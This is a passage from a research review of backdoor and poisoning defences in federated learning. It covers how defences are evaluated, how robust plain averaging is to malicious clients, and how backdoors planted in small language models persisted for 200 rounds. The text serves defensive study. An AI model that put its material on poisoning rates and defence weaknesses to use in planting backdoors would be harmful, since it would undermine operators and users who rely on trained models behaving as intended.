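Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences, most of them about models trained in one place. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent on ImageNet. About 5 per cent of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run. Many did not discuss how the defence affects a model that nobody has attacked, which is probably the situation an operator would face most of the time.

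The review found that designers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58 per cent of defences. This contradicts its introduction, which says that defences are "almost never" tested against one. But the count doesn't measure how hard the designers tried to defeat their own defences, so fewer than 58 per cent may have faced a serious adaptive attack.

Abad and colleagues also reran 15 defences against five attacks on three image datasets. Several worked well on MNIST, but on ImageNet only Metasift stopped the backdoors and kept the model accurate. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model's accuracy or failed to finish. The researchers also repeated one experiment ten times. Main-task accuracy was similar each time, but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Averages over three runs, such as those Fenaux and colleagues report, may therefore be imprecise.

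The reruns used each defence's default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates some of them. The comparison is still a fair test of what an operator would get without knowing the attack, because that operator can't tune a defence by measuring attack success. None of the reruns was federated, so they support caution about small benchmarks but give little evidence of how federated detectors rank.

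### Risk in deployed systems

Attack papers can also overstate the threat. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that most experiments assumed too many malicious clients. They found that plain averaging, then the only rule used in deployed systems, was already fairly robust to attacks on general accuracy. When 0.1 per cent of clients poisoned their data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent. Attackers did more damage by editing their updates. When 0.01 per cent of clients did this, equivalent to 100,000 devices in a system with a billion phones, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent.

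For backdoors, the best support comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that attacks were much less successful when fewer than 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Even the benchmark by Dao and colleagues is harsh by this standard, because its share of malicious clients is ten times as large. The argument is weaker if an attacker can register fake clients cheaply, because the cost of an attack then depends on how well the operator checks devices, not on how many phones there are.

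Language models may be more vulnerable. Dao and colleagues attacked two small, undefended ones: a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments and a tweet classifier. Attack success stayed above 95 per cent even 200 rounds after the attackers had stopped. The models had fewer than 20 million parameters, whereas the largest model that the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories trained together had 70 billion. It is uncertain whether norm limits, noise or removal would work similarly at that size.

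In such a small federation, one compromised member would be a third of all clients, so the number of clients gives no protection. Filtering would not help much either. Krum's proof needs at least five clients to tolerate a single attacker, and with three clients a server has too few updates to tell what is normal. The members would have to rely mainly on contracts, well-maintained software and knowing who the other members are.
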